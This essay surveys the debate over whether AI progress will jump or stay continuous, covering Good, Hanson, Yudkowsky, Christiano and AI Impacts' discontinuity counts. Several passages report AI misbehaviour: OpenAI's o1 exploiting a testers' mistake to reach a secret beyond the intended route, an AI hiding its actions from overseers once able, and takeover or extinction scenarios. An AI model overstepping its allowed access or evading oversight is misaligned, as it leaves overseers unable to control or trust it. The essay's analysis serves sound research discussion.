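# Forecasting sudden jumps in AI: theories of optimization against trends and base rates

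## The question and how the dispute arose

Forecasting sudden jumps in artificial intelligence (AI) means judging whether AI systems will keep improving roughly along their present trend or will at some point leap well ahead of it. If progress is continuous, developers and governments will meet weaker versions of a dangerous system before they meet the dangerous one, and can learn from them. A jump could deprive them of that chance. Nobody has yet seen a machine go from human ability to something far beyond it, so forecasters cannot rely on direct experience, and they disagree about what to rely on instead.

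Some forecasters reason from theory, using general claims about what intelligence and optimization are to derive how AI should behave or how quickly it should improve. In this literature, optimization is any process that searches a large space of possibilities and finds the rare ones that meet some criterion. Natural selection and engineering are both examples. Other forecasters use trends and base rates, extending measured curves and counting how often similar cases turned out a given way. Many in the first group expect a sharp jump, while many in the second expect fast but continuous change.

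### Fast, accelerating, or discontinuous

Much confusion comes from treating three claims as one. Progress may be fast, meaning that capability rises a lot each year. It may accelerate, meaning that each year's rise is larger than the one before. Or it may jump, meaning that a single step lands far above the earlier trend. Any one of these can happen without the others, as three imaginary capability scores show.

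| Year | Steep line | Bending curve | Stepped curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 150 | 101 | 101 |
| 2 | 200 | 103 | 102 |
| 3 | 250 | 107 | 132 |
| 4 | 300 | 115 | 133 |

The steep line gains 50 points every year, without accelerating or jumping. The bending curve accelerates, with its yearly gain doubling from 1 to 2 to 4 to 8, but it gains only 15 points in four years. The stepped curve gains one point a year, except in the third year, when it gains 30. Despite that jump, it ends far below the steep line. A curve can also be dangerous without a jump. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* compares continuous AI progress to the face of Mount Everest, which nobody would want to ski down even though no point is much higher than the point a millimetre away.

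The research group AI Impacts has put a number on jumps. In AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a discontinuity is abrupt progress far above what extrapolation would have led one to expect, and its size is the number of years by which the progress came early:

discontinuity = (new value − last value) ÷ earlier yearly rate − years elapsed

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives a worked example. A measure stands at 600 units and has been rising by 2 units a year, and five years later an invention raises it to 800. That 200-unit gain would have taken 100 years at the old rate. Subtracting the five years that passed leaves a discontinuity of 95 years. AI Impacts calls discontinuities of 10 to 100 years moderate and those of 100 years or more large. By this measure, the stepped curve in the table has a moderate discontinuity of 29 years,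 and the steep line has none, regardless of its slope.

A weakness of the measure is that someone must first decide what the earlier trend was. AI Impacts found eleven moderate discontinuities in the tonnage of the Royal Navy's largest warships between 1637 and 1876 when it treated the growth as linear or exponential. But a hyperbola (a curve that steepens faster than any exponential) also fits the same record, and leaves no discontinuity above ten years. For this reason, AI Impacts calls a discontinuity "robust" only if a researcher judged it to be a clear break from a well-formed trend.

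"Takeoff", by contrast, means the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond human ability. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* did much to popularize the term, classified takeoffs as slow, medium or fast by the calendar time between those two points, as *Redefining Fast Takeoff* recounts. A takeoff can therefore be fast and smooth, or slow with a jump in the middle.

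Both end points are hard to pin down, and Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, proposes measuring takeoff by progress in physical technology instead. The baseline is the average pace at which people have improved batteries, materials, robots and spacecraft over the past twenty years. The measure is how many years of progress at that pace each calendar year would bring if AI could do all the intellectual work in those fields. On the classic fast view, AI improves itself to a vastly superhuman level within months, and centuries' worth of technology follows in months, weeks or even days. On the view that people in the field call slow, the feedback loop also has to run through factories and other physical work, so the change takes several years, which is still extremely fast by ordinary standards. Cotra suspects that most people who are unworried about AI expect no takeoff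 at all, only that AI scientists would speed research up modestly or keep it from slowing down.

### The inside view and the outside view

The vocabulary for the dispute over method comes from a project that took much longer than its team expected. In 1976 the psychologist Daniel Kahneman was working with a team in Israel on a high-school curriculum about judgment and decision making. He asked everyone to write down how long a complete draft would take, and the answers ranged from 18 to 30 months. Then he asked the team's curriculum expert how similar teams had fared from the same stage. The expert said that about 40 per cent had given up and none of the rest had taken less than seven years. The draft took about eight years. Kahneman and Dan Lovallo told the story in a paper that *Kahneman's Planning Anecdote* quotes at length.

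Each member's slip of paper recorded an inside view, an estimate based on the details of the project itself. The expert's second answer was an outside view, which sets those details aside and relies on statistics from a group of similar cases, called the reference class. The story is striking because the expert held both views but had not connected them.

Choosing the class was easy in that case, but it is harder for a film or a new book. Conversable Economist's *Reference Class Forecasting* (2023) reports a 2023 interview in which Kahneman advised trying more than one class and thinking further if their statistics disagree. For AI they may disagree badly, because a forecaster who classes AI as a "new technology" will look up a different record from one who classes it as a "new intelligent species".

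The meaning of "outside view" has also drifted. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Taboo "Outside View"*, Daniel Kokotajlo, who later became known for detailed AI scenarios, complained that people had begun to use the term for trend extrapolation, for deference to experts, and even for the feeling that a claim sounds like science fiction. His rough impression was that only a fifth of uses involved a reference class at all. This matters because most of the evidence for the outside view is about reference classes. Trend extrapolation is a separate technique and needs its own evidence.

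### From Good's argument to the debate of 2008

The idea of a sudden jump in machine intelligence goes back at least to the British statistician I. J. Good, who in 1965 defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and Good concluded that there would be an "intelligence explosion". He estimated that such a machine would more probably than not exist before the end of the twentieth century. Both the argument and the estimate appear in organism.earth's collection *All quotes from Irving John Good*. Later writers use the term recursive self-improvement for AI improving AI so that each gain helps to produce the next.

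The date was wrong, but the error doesn't undermine Good's argument, because the argument includes no rate of improvement. Good's premises don't determine whether one round of improvement takes an afternoon or a decade, or whether the gains shrink from round to round. Almost all later disputes about takeoff are about these questions. Yudkowsky's 2013 technical report *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, which opens with Good's paragraph, was an attempt to start answering them.

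The best-known advocate of forecasting from theory is Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley. In late 2008 he debated the question with Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, in a long series of blog posts. The posts make up most of *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). "Foom" is slang for an AI very quickly improving its own abilities.

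Hanson opened with an imaginary company, UberTool, whose tools improve one another so well that it plans to work in secret until it can take over the world economy. He asked what would persuade an investor that this had even a tiny chance. His nearest real case was Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 how computer tools could help build better computer tools. Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968, but a few years later he lost most of his funding and the team dispersed. Yudkowsky found it "flabbergasting" to compare Engelbart's mouse with a self-improving AI.

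Hanson, like Yudkowsky, thought that very fast change was possible. He counted perhaps four occasions on which a much faster mode of growth had appeared with little warning (animal brains, humans, farming and industry) and projected from them that another might well come within a century. The change would take a few years at most, and growth would then have a doubling time of a week to a month. As Hanson summed it up, their largest disagreement was over how likely a single AI program was to go suddenly and without warning from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put the chance below 1 per cent and took Yudkowsky to put it above 10 per cent.

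Behind those numbers lay a difference over method. Hanson leaned on concepts from the economics of growth, which many researchers had tried out on many cases. Yudkowsky replied with a division of forecasting problems into three kinds:

- Where each part of a problem is precisely predictable, as with the path of a moon rocket, a "strong inside view" can calculate an outcome that nobody has seen before.
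- Where the problem resembles many earlier ones with similar causes, as with a curriculum project, the outside view wins.
- Where the underlying causes themselves change, Yudkowsky held that the outside view breaks down into quarrels over which cases are similar. What remains is a "weak inside view", which models the causes and yields loose, qualitative conclusions.

Yudkowsky placed self-improving AI in the last group. He added that it had never occurred to him that his theory of optimization should yield numbers until Hanson proposed checking it against historical growth rates.

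### The systems that came instead

In 2008, Hanson listed two feasible routes to machine intelligence, programs that people write by hand and computer emulations of human brains. The systems that now matter were built in a third way, through training that produces skills nobody wrote by hand. A modern language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. As developers feed it text, the network assigns a probability to every possible next word or word fragment, and a procedure called gradient descent shifts all the numbers slightly in the direction that would have made the actual next word more probable. After trillions of such steps, the network predicts text well. To predict the next line of a proof or a computer program well, it needs internal machinery that tracks what the proof or program is doing. Developers then train the network further on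 tasks, strengthening whatever led to correct answers or to responses that people preferred.

More computing power, or "compute", makes it possible to train a larger network on more text. A larger network can store more patterns, including subtler ones, and with more text, learning general patterns helps more than memorising fragments. In 2020 researchers at OpenAI, the company behind the GPT models, found that prediction error fell by roughly the same fraction with each tenfold increase in compute, across many such increases. This changed the dispute because it gave forecasters a measured curve for AI itself. But the curve describes average error in predicting text. Forecasters cannot use it alone to determine the level of error at which a model will be able to run a company or design its successor, and either ability could arrive suddenly even if error falls smoothly.

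### Christiano's test and the conversations of 2021

By then Paul Christiano, who was working at OpenAI and later founded the Alignment Research Center, had restated the case for continuity. *Takeoff speeds*, an essay he published on 24 February 2018, became the standard reference for forecasting from trends. It contrasts a breakthrough within a small group with a continuous acceleration spread across a large firm or the wider economy. Christiano (2018) expects the latter because somebody will usually build a slightly worse version of a powerful system first.

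The essay's most useful contribution was Christiano's testable prediction that world output would double over some complete four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. Growth of 3 per cent a year doubles output in about 23 years. Doubling it in four years requires growth of about 19 per cent a year, and doubling it in one year requires 100 per cent. Under Christiano's "slow" takeoff, the world economy would therefore grow several times faster than it does today before anything more extreme happened. Yudkowsky expected no such period. Commenting on the essay in September 2021, he wrote that his main scenario had growth staying near 5 per cent a year until an AI abruptly killed everyone (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). The test distinguishes the two views clearly, but on Yudkowsky's account the economic figures would look ordinary until it was too late to learn from them.

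That exchange was part of a series of chatroom conversations held through the autumn of 2021, which MIRI published almost unedited. MIRI (2021) posted the session on Christiano's essay on 22 November. Yudkowsky took part throughout, often alongside Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director. The other participants worked in AI safety research outside MIRI: Christiano; Richard Ngo of OpenAI; Ajeya Cotra of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, who had written a long report on when transformative AI might arrive; and Rohin Shah of DeepMind.

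The talks began with alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what their developers intend, and soon turned to forecasting. According to MIRI's summary, Christiano thought that the basic technology for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with the breadth of human thought, already existed in models such as GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, and that steady scaling over the coming decades would lead to AGI. Yudkowsky thought that nobody yet knew how to build AGI, and that it would probably arrive unexpectedly and lead very quickly to world-changing abilities. Ngo doubted that Yudkowsky's notion of "consequentialism", meaning the choice of actions by their predicted outcomes, was of much use for predicting what powerful AI would be like. One discussion, from 23 September to 2 October, covered general rules for forecasting technology. Yudkowsky also wrote a fictional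 dialogue criticizing Cotra's method, which estimated the compute that advanced AI would need by comparison with biology. In December Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, replied that Cotra's report offered a soft upper bound on when AGI would arrive, not a point estimate.

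## The case for forecasting from theories of optimization

Yudkowsky and Soares reason from the work a very capable AI would have to do to the kind of machine that could do it. They argue, roughly, that solving hard new problems requires a search for actions that lead to a chosen outcome. In their view, the machinery for this search is simple, so it works in many domains, and training on harder and harder tasks will tend to produce it. A mind that has it can then improve the process that made it. Yudkowsky might object to this summary, since he asked readers of the 2021 conversations not to single out any one point as his main argument. His reason was that what he argues depends on where the other person is stuck.

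### Searching for outcomes

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky defines optimization power as the ability to steer the future towards outcomes that rank high in some order of preference, and intelligence as the ability to do this efficiently and across many domains. Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, could only play chess. Bees build hives and beavers build dams, but a human engineer can study both and design a dam with a honeycomb structure. Natural selection also works across domains, but very slowly. A mutation that gives a 3 per cent advantage takes about 768 generations to spread through a population of 100,000, whereas a programmer can design a mechanism with hundreds of interacting parts in a day.

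Yudkowsky calls the structure behind this steering consequentialism, meaning that a system chooses actions by their predicted outcomes, though not necessarily in words. In the 2021 conversations, he gave the example of a cat hunting a mouse. If the mouse starts somewhere else, the cat moves its limbs differently but still catches the mouse. Something about the cat must be selecting movements by where they lead, even if nobody could find the selection in any single neuron.

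Ngo asked why an AI could not instead follow something like a rule of obedience. Yudkowsky answered by comparing a hunter-gatherer with a book of regulations. The world responds to actions in complicated ways, so even a simple goal can require complicated behaviour. A rule book that matched the hunter-gatherer's results would need a separate rule for nearly every situation, far more than anyone could write. Writing rules for an unsolved problem is even harder, because nobody yet knows which rules would work.

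Ngo then proposed a planner that only writes down plans for hypothetical situations. Yudkowsky agreed that such a system could exist and would be somewhat less dangerous. But he argued that its plans would still be good because the planner had searched for steps that lead to a result, and that anyone who fed it the real situation and carried out its plan would have the dangerous system. On this view, the consequentialism lies in the task, because a plan is a path through time to an outcome, whatever kind of machine produces it.

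### Why the ability should spread

The next step in the argument is that this structure is small compared with the brain or network that contains it, and so carries over to new problems. In 2008 Yudkowsky pointed out to Hanson that people have a part of the brain for vision but none for designing cars. The abilities that helped our ancestors chip flint handaxes and outwit one another were enough for their descendants to build nuclear power stations, although natural selection never rewarded nuclear engineering.

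Yudkowsky gives the example of an AI system that learns to drive only red cars. It will also be able to drive blue ones, because almost nothing it has learned depends on the paint. He thinks that the abilities to prove theorems, run experiments and gain power over people overlap in a similar way. He also thinks that anyone who does not know what these abilities have in common will overestimate how easily developers could build one without the others. He supports his view with coherence theorems, according to which an agent that breaks certain rules of choice exposes itself to a sure loss.

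A collection of special tricks may be enough for an easy task, but a hard task contains many subproblems. Yudkowsky argued that a set of overlapping patterns that helps with all of them is easier to find than a separate solution for each. Training on harder tasks should therefore be more likely to produce this general machinery, whether or not developers want it. In 2022 Soares called the expected result the "sharp left turn". At some point an AI's abilities begin to extend far beyond its training, into fields such as physics and bioengineering, while the methods that kept it aligned do not extend with them.

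Ngo doubted that the abilities are so tightly linked. Natural selection shaped people to survive and compete in groups, and nobody needs to train a mathematical AI to do either. He imagined a system trained on scientific experiments that last a few hours or days. It might be superb at those but lose track of what it was doing over a month, because it was never trained to remember for that long. Ngo thought GPT-3 was evidence against Hanson's view, since Hanson had expected each domain to need its own training. He thought it was also, to some extent, evidence against Yudkowsky's, since the model could do some reasoning but showed little sign of pursuing goals. Yudkowsky replied that GPT-3 had memorized an enormous number of shallow patterns, and that he did not expect more layers of the same kind to produce AGI on their own.

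He also conceded to Ngo that his model of intelligence rules out very little. For example, a shallow system might use broad memory and deep search to prove a theorem somewhat beyond human reach, without understanding mathematics as people do. His claim was that the easiest route to a very capable system, and so the default one, goes through the general machinery. That is plausible, but nobody has derived how likely it is, or how hard a task must be before the machinery appears. Two people who accept every step of the argument so far could still disagree by decades about when the general ability will arrive, and one of them could expect it to arrive gradually.

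### Returns on cognitive reinvestment

The argument for a jump becomes more definite once AI does AI research. Yudkowsky's 2013 report is about what he calls returns on cognitive reinvestment. An AI, or a population of AIs, uses its thinking to get more computing power, faster computers or better algorithms. These let it do more thinking, which it can use in the same way. The outcome depends on how much each round returns. Yudkowsky labels this return k, after the number in reactor physics that determines whether a chain reaction dies out or grows, and sketches three possible worlds.

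| Return on each round | Assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|
| k below 1: "fizzle" | Each further gain in ability takes exponentially more work | AI as able as the best human scientists adds little, and life goes on mostly as before |
| k slightly above 1: "combustion" | AIs reinvest about as productively as the world economy does now | Growth speeds up gradually, perhaps until the economy doubles every month to a year |
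| k far above 1, with quick rounds: "explosion" | AIs can improve their own minds, which people have never been able to do | One system pulls far ahead before anyone builds new chip factories |

Self-improvement fizzles almost at once if work of size w returns only the natural logarithm of w. An AI that puts in 1,000 units of work gets back about 6.908. If it adds those to the original 1,000 and tries again, it gets about 6.915, and the round after that raises the return by less than 0.00001.

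For the explosion, Yudkowsky's simplest illustration uses Moore's law, the long-running trend in which computing power doubles every 18 months or so. Human engineers produced that trend while thinking at a constant speed. Now suppose that the engineers are themselves programs, running on the chips they design. The first doubling takes 18 months. The engineers then think twice as fast, so the second takes 9 months, the third 4.5, and the series adds up to 36 months, by which time the speed is infinite. In continuous form, let y be the time that the engineers experience and t the time on the calendar. If chip speed grows as e^y, and experienced time passes at the speed of the chips, then

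dy/dt = e^y, so that y = −ln(c − t) and speed = 1 ÷ (c − t)

where c is a constant. The speed becomes infinite when t reaches c. The curve is a hyperbola, although the engineers only ever experience ordinary exponential progress.

Yudkowsky uses the example only to argue that a trend produced by researchers working at human speed should bend upwards when the researchers speed up. He does not believe the infinity or the 36 months. The trend could stay straight only if chips became harder to design just as AIs took over designing them, and he sees no reason to expect that coincidence.

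He also expects faster chips to matter less than better algorithms. He informally ranks better-designed minds first, larger or faster minds second, and extra minds last, arguing that no number of chimpanzees could do the work of one human scientist. An AI can also use better algorithms immediately, so its gains start compounding sooner. An investment that returns a tenth of a per cent every hour, with the gains reinvested, grows more than 6,000-fold in a year, far more than one that takes the whole year to return a hundredfold. A self-improving AI would therefore rewrite its code and rent existing computers long before it built a chip factory.

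Yudkowsky derives from this what he calls a "bottleneck or breakthrough" pattern. Most systems would stall without human help, a few would improve themselves without stalling, and a system would be unlikely to improve itself at a slow, steady pace. In 2013 he allowed that a breakthrough might take months or years, or days or seconds, to reach superintelligence. In 2021 he told Ngo that he expected less than five years to pass between the arrival of roughly human-level AGI and the point when someone could turn it into something able to destroy the world. The upper end of that range overlaps with what many people in the field call a slow takeoff.

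The size of k is an empirical matter, and the evidence Yudkowsky surveys is mixed. In computer chess, exponential growth in computing power produced only linear gains in playing strength, but better programs produced large gains. Deep Blue had a rating of about 2,700 on hardware that ran 11.8 billion operations a second, while a later program, Deep Rybka 3, reached 3,202 on 2.4 billion. The number of scientific papers grows exponentially, but in Yudkowsky's cynical opinion, yearly progress in many fields stays about constant. He concludes that no single law covers all these cases, and proposes that each side write down its assumed return curves so that some can be ruled out using historical evidence.

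Researchers have since taken up that programme. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) adopts Yudkowsky's definition and reports that returns to software research may be high enough for growth to keep accelerating, but that the evidence is inconclusive. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives a formal condition under which progress outruns the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, which credits the term "recursive self-improvement" to Yudkowsky, extends it to include the stage when people still do almost all the work.

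Yudkowsky said in 2021 that he had always meant recursive self-improvement as the way for AI to go far beyond human level, not as the way it would first reach that level. He admitted that he had failed to consider how far AI could get on large amounts of hardware alone.

### The step from chimpanzees to humans

The best evidence that a modest change in a mind can have enormous effects is that this seems to have happened in human evolution. A human brain is about four times the size of a chimpanzee's and has broadly the same parts. In Yudkowsky's view, chimpanzees have nearly all of the biological technology behind human intelligence but much less than a tenth of humans' effect on the world.

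Yudkowsky draws a second lesson from the brain's energy use. The human brain uses about 20 per cent of the body's energy. If further thinking brought no benefit, natural selection should have shrunk the brain after any mutation that let it do the same work with less energy, leaving more energy for the rest of the body. Instead, our ancestors' brains grew. He infers that better brain "algorithms" made additional brain tissue more valuable, much as cheaper lighting can lead people to spend more on light. There is also no sign in the fossil record that each improvement took far longer than the last. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. He calls this last comparison greatly oversimplified, but thinks a closer analysis supports it.

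Yudkowsky himself raises an obvious objection to this inference. Individual humans may not be so much cleverer than individual chimpanzees. Our ancestors may instead have crossed a one-time threshold when they became able to pass on knowledge through language, and billions of people have added to that knowledge since. In that case, a better brain would not repeat the gain. Yudkowsky accepts that humans crossed thresholds of this kind, but he finds it hard to believe that so young a species has crossed all of them, when people still cannot copy a skill from one brain to another, move onto larger hardware or edit their own code. He grants, however, that growth records alone can hardly settle the matter.

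*Continuing the takeoffs debate* quotes Christiano's 2018 reply that a chimpanzee's success depends very little on making technology, doing science or accumulating culture. Natural selection therefore did little to favor these abilities, and simple changes that would have made chimpanzees much better at all three could go unused for millions of years. AI developers, by contrast, are trying to build useful systems. If a simple change makes AI much more useful, they will probably adopt it early, while their systems are still weak, and usefulness will then rise fairly smoothly.

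Ngo's *Continuing the takeoffs debate* restates this argument in terms of culture. Much of the human advantage comes from knowledge that people inherit from one another, so Ngo asks whether simple changes would make chimpanzees much better at accumulating culture, and whether AI developers will keep pursuing every simple change that would bring a large gain. In this form, Christiano's argument holds only if developers don't neglect some ability as natural selection neglected culture. If they do, they could discover it late and get a sudden jump. In a comment headed *Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals) that would make them much better at accumulating culture?*, a reader says the first question is easy, since humans did evolve, and that the argument depends on whether people would overlook such changes.

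In April 2023, Pope raised a further objection in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*. For most of evolutionary history, nearly everything an animal learned in its lifetime died with it. Culture removed that handicap, and human abilities rose sharply. Developers do not throw away what a network has learned at the end of each generation, so Pope sees no similar handicap left to remove.

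Yudkowsky answered Christiano at length in September 2021. He accepted that progress towards generality should look at least somewhat different when engineers are aiming for it, and he found it plausible that the first general AIs would be weaker than people. But he thought the human case was still evidence that minds themselves have points where a small change in design adds many abilities at once, and that whether such points exist doesn't depend on what natural selection favoured. He complained that Christiano had given reasons why AI might be different without saying what curve its progress would follow instead, and had then gone back to assuming smooth progress as though it needed no defence.

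He added that gradual increases in ability can have abrupt effects. An AI that can hide 95 per cent of what it is doing has good reason to behave well, but loses that reason once it can hide everything. Regulators may also hold back useful precursors, so that a system with 90 per cent of the final technology never has 10 per cent of the final impact. He could not think of a cryptocurrency released a year before Bitcoin that had 95 per cent of its ideas and 10 per cent of its transactions.

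Human evolution shows that small changes to a mind can sometimes greatly increase its abilities, but it is much weaker evidence that AI companies will come upon such changes suddenly. Christiano has a good explanation of why natural selection passed over the relevant changes for so long, although it applies to AI only if developers can recognize and measure the abilities that matter. Both sides also rely on a single event whose causes are still disputed. That event was sudden only by the standards of evolution. Yudkowsky has suggested that its equivalent in AI might take a month or an hour, but no one knows how to convert evolutionary time into laboratory time.

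### Why past cases might mislead

Yudkowsky objects that the outside view fails once the underlying causes change, and this objection also applies to trend lines. He asked the futurist Ray Kurzweil why his chart showed Moore's law continuing unchanged past the point where a $1,000 computer would be a billion times as powerful as a human brain. Yudkowsky expected such machines to be designing the chips by then. Kurzweil suggested that chips might become harder to design at the same rate as the designers improved.

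Yudkowsky draws his precedent from economics. The Phillips curve was a well-measured relationship in which higher inflation went with lower unemployment. When the US central bank let inflation rise to create jobs, employers and workers came to expect the inflation, and the curve shifted. The economist Robert Lucas concluded in 1976 that forecasters should predict the effects of a new policy by modelling the behaviour that produces the curve. Yudkowsky wants forecasters to treat AI progress the same way, by modelling how hard the problems are and how able the researchers are.

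Yudkowsky also gave examples of the disputes over reference classes he had complained about in 2008. Kurzweil put self-improving AI in a class with Moore's law, Hanson put it with earlier jumps in growth, and an online commenter put it with "beliefs in coming of a new world", which have a success rate of zero. Yudkowsky knows of no way to settle such a dispute, whereas rival causal models at least give people something to check. Hanson answered that new theories are far too easy to invent. Yudkowsky concedes part of this, since a complicated model with little data behind it can go wrong in many ways.

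His preferred model often doesn't describe the steps that lead to an outcome. He compares optimization to a friend driving you to the airport in a strange city, when you can predict the destination but none of the turns.

### The case in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

Yudkowsky and Soares restated the argument for general readers in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published in September 2025. They conclude that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like present methods and present understanding, everyone will die, but they do not say when. The book drops much of their older vocabulary. It describes intelligence as the work of predicting and steering the world, and it replaces the term "consequentialism" with a chapter on how machines come to behave as if they want things.

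The largest change is that the theory now has to explain modern AI. Yudkowsky and Soares write that developers grow these systems rather than craft them, so nobody chooses what goes on inside. Training strengthens whatever leads to success, and success on hard tasks tends to come from persistence, finding ways around obstacles, and keeping the same aim when the first plan fails. Their example is o1, a reasoning model that OpenAI tested on computer-security puzzles in 2024. In one puzzle, the server that o1 was supposed to break into had failed to start. The model searched the network, found another opening that the testers had left by mistake, and used it to start the server with a command that revealed the secret text.

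Self-improvement remains in the book as one of several advantages that machines would have over people, alongside faster hardware and the ability to copy a trained mind. Yudkowsky and Soares still make the comparison with evolution, but they now use it mainly to argue about goals. Natural selection favoured people who left descendants, but the people it produced invented contraception. The book also includes a long fictional scenario that follows an AI called Sable from its training run to human extinction, which Yudkowsky and Soares offer as one possible route among many.

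The o1 episode supports some steps of the argument better than others. Nobody had taught the model that trick, and it did what a search for outcomes would do when the expected method failed. But OpenAI had trained o1 to solve hard technical problems, and getting around a broken server is fairly close to that training. Ngo could accept this account of the episode and still expect such persistence to develop task by task, slowly enough for people to observe.

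## The case for forecasting from trends and base rates

Forecasters who rely on trends can accept much of what Yudkowsky and Soares believe about machines that search for outcomes, because the forecasters' argument is mainly about the people who build the machines. Developers compete, copy one another and seldom take long to make an easy, profitable improvement, so a new system is usually only somewhat better than the last. Christiano developed this argument for AI. Katja Grace and others at AI Impacts checked how often past technologies had improved suddenly, and Hanson studied how the growth rates of whole economies had changed.

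### A slightly worse system first

In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano argues that before an incredibly intelligent AI there would be a slightly worse one, which would already transform the world, bringing almost as much growth and military power. The better system would therefore arrive in a world its predecessors had changed, and its owner's rivals would have systems nearly as good.

Christiano argues that profit would keep developers from skipping the intermediate stage. If a company could raise enough money to train an AI able to take over the world, then six months earlier somebody else could almost certainly have raised half as much, trained a less capable AI that would still transform the world, and made enormous profits in the meantime. Christiano expects people to see AGI coming and invest heavily, so few such opportunities should stay open for long. A large jump would then require a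 discovery with no useful approximation, or a field in which hardly anyone was working.

Much of the essay discusses reasons AI might jump anyway. Yudkowsky quoted Christiano's replies one by one in the commentary that opens their 2021 exchange.

| Proposed source of a jump | Christiano's reply |
|---|---|
| One missing insight, or "secret sauce" | This is uncommon in the history of technology, and past AI applications have depended relatively little on key insights |
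| A threshold at which AI becomes general | If generality is so useful, designers will accept higher cost or lower speed to get it early, in weak systems |
| Self-improvement | AI that is mediocre at improving AI will come before AI that is great at it |
| Powerful AI spreads at once, while today's spreads slowly | Some AI in between will take an intermediate time to spread |
| The last human leaves a process | By then people will be adding a little to output, not holding it back |

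Self-improvement matters most here, because Yudkowsky's case for an explosion depends on it. In the conversation that followed, Christiano said he expected that at some point AI would make people and machines together twice as productive at AI research. The next doubling might take six months, and the one after that three. Yudkowsky got the same kind of shrinking series from Moore's law, and both series end in an explosion. But Christiano thought that when AI overtook human researchers, the two would be improving AI about equally fast. AI would then need about a year to double its impact, rather than a few weeks, so people would have time to notice. He thought a sudden takeoff very likely, though, if people could not or would not use AI to speed up AI research and then one day changed their minds.

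The board game Go shows how much of this depends on investment. Yudkowsky regarded AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat a leading professional in 2016, as a clear break in the trend. In a second conversation, among Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky, Christiano estimated the size of the break using Elo, a rating scale calculated from wins and losses. Go programs had been gaining about 200 Elo points a year. AlphaZero, a successor that learned by playing against itself, was rated about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012. At the earlier rate, that gain would have taken 16 years, but it took five, which put AlphaZero 11 years ahead of the trend. Christiano had started the conversation with an estimate of five or six years. After subtracting some of the 11 years to account for better hardware and a likely overestimate in the ratings, he settled on about ten. By AI Impacts' definition,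 this is just large enough to be a moderate discontinuity.

Christiano's explanation was that very few people had worked on Go until DeepMind put a large team on it, whereas he expected companies to spend "a boatload of money" on every technology that leads to AGI. Yudkowsky suspected that somebody had picked, in hindsight, a unit of measurement that made Go look predictable. Christiano answered that his graph of earlier progress dated from 2014, before AlphaGo existed. The case supports his view that sudden jumps happen more easily in neglected fields. It also shows that one well-funded laboratory can find a neglected field inside AI.

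### What world output can reveal

Christiano made the argument testable by predicting that world output would complete a four-year doubling before its first one-year doubling. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* quotes the more general form, in which an eight-year doubling also precedes the first two-year doubling. Output suits an argument based on profit because it adds up everything that people will pay for. It has also grown smoothly. In the same post, a chart of British output shows the Industrial Revolution as part of an ordinary-looking exponential curve.

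Yudkowsky thinks that world output is a poor measure of progress in AI. It is the sum of a vast number of products, each of which passes through several bottlenecks, so the total stays smooth even when one stage improves dramatically. He therefore expects output to stay on trend until an AI can bypass the economy altogether. He also pointed out that laws hold output back, since governments could raise it enormously by opening borders and permitting more housing but choose not to. An AI that translates perfectly would not remove the legal barriers to hiring abroad. Designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day would not help much either, because most of the delay comes after the design.

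Yudkowsky also objected that the test requires a peculiar kind of AI, one general enough to double the economy in four years but unable to build a much better AI. It also requires that nobody else build the better AI during those four years. He asked what such a system would look like and complained that believers in smooth progress never described one.

Christiano replied that his forecast already included realistic bottlenecks, and he named some earlier signs to watch for. In 2021 he estimated that the world spent around $10 billion a year on AI research and around $100 billion on hardware research. He expected spending to reach trillions of dollars before anything like a takeoff, along with soaring valuations for AI companies and a rush to build chip factories. Yudkowsky observed that the prices of Bitcoin and Tesla shares had also soared, with little effect on housing or steel.

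Yudkowsky's point about bottlenecks weakens the test more than it weakens the argument behind it. AI could improve quite smoothly in laboratories while regulation kept it from affecting economic output. If output then doubled in a year with no slower doubling first, the cause might be a sudden change in deployment rather than in ability. But a four-year doubling would be strong evidence for Christiano, because it should not happen on Yudkowsky's account.

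### A count of past jumps

If Christiano is right, large jumps should be rare in any quantity that people value and measure. To find out how rare, AI Impacts collected about ninety suggestions of technologies that might have jumped, by asking on Facebook and Quora, offering a bounty, and searching Google for pictures of abrupt graphs. Its researchers then looked for a long record of some relevant quantity, such as the amount of cotton one worker could clean in a day. They left out quantities that nobody cares about, like the number of live fish in Times Square. When they described the method, they had not finished investigating about fifty of the suggestions.

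AI Impacts reports results for 38 trends in about 21 areas, measuring each jump by the number of years of earlier progress it equaled. Twenty trends had at least one jump of ten years or more, and fifteen had at least one of a hundred years or more. There were 88 jumps in all, 39 of them large. But many of these came from sparse or ragged data, and the researchers judged only 14 of the large ones to be clear breaks. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes each of the ten events that caused those 14.

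| Event | What jumped | Years ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | More than 1,000 |
| SS *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of ships | About 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude | 227 |
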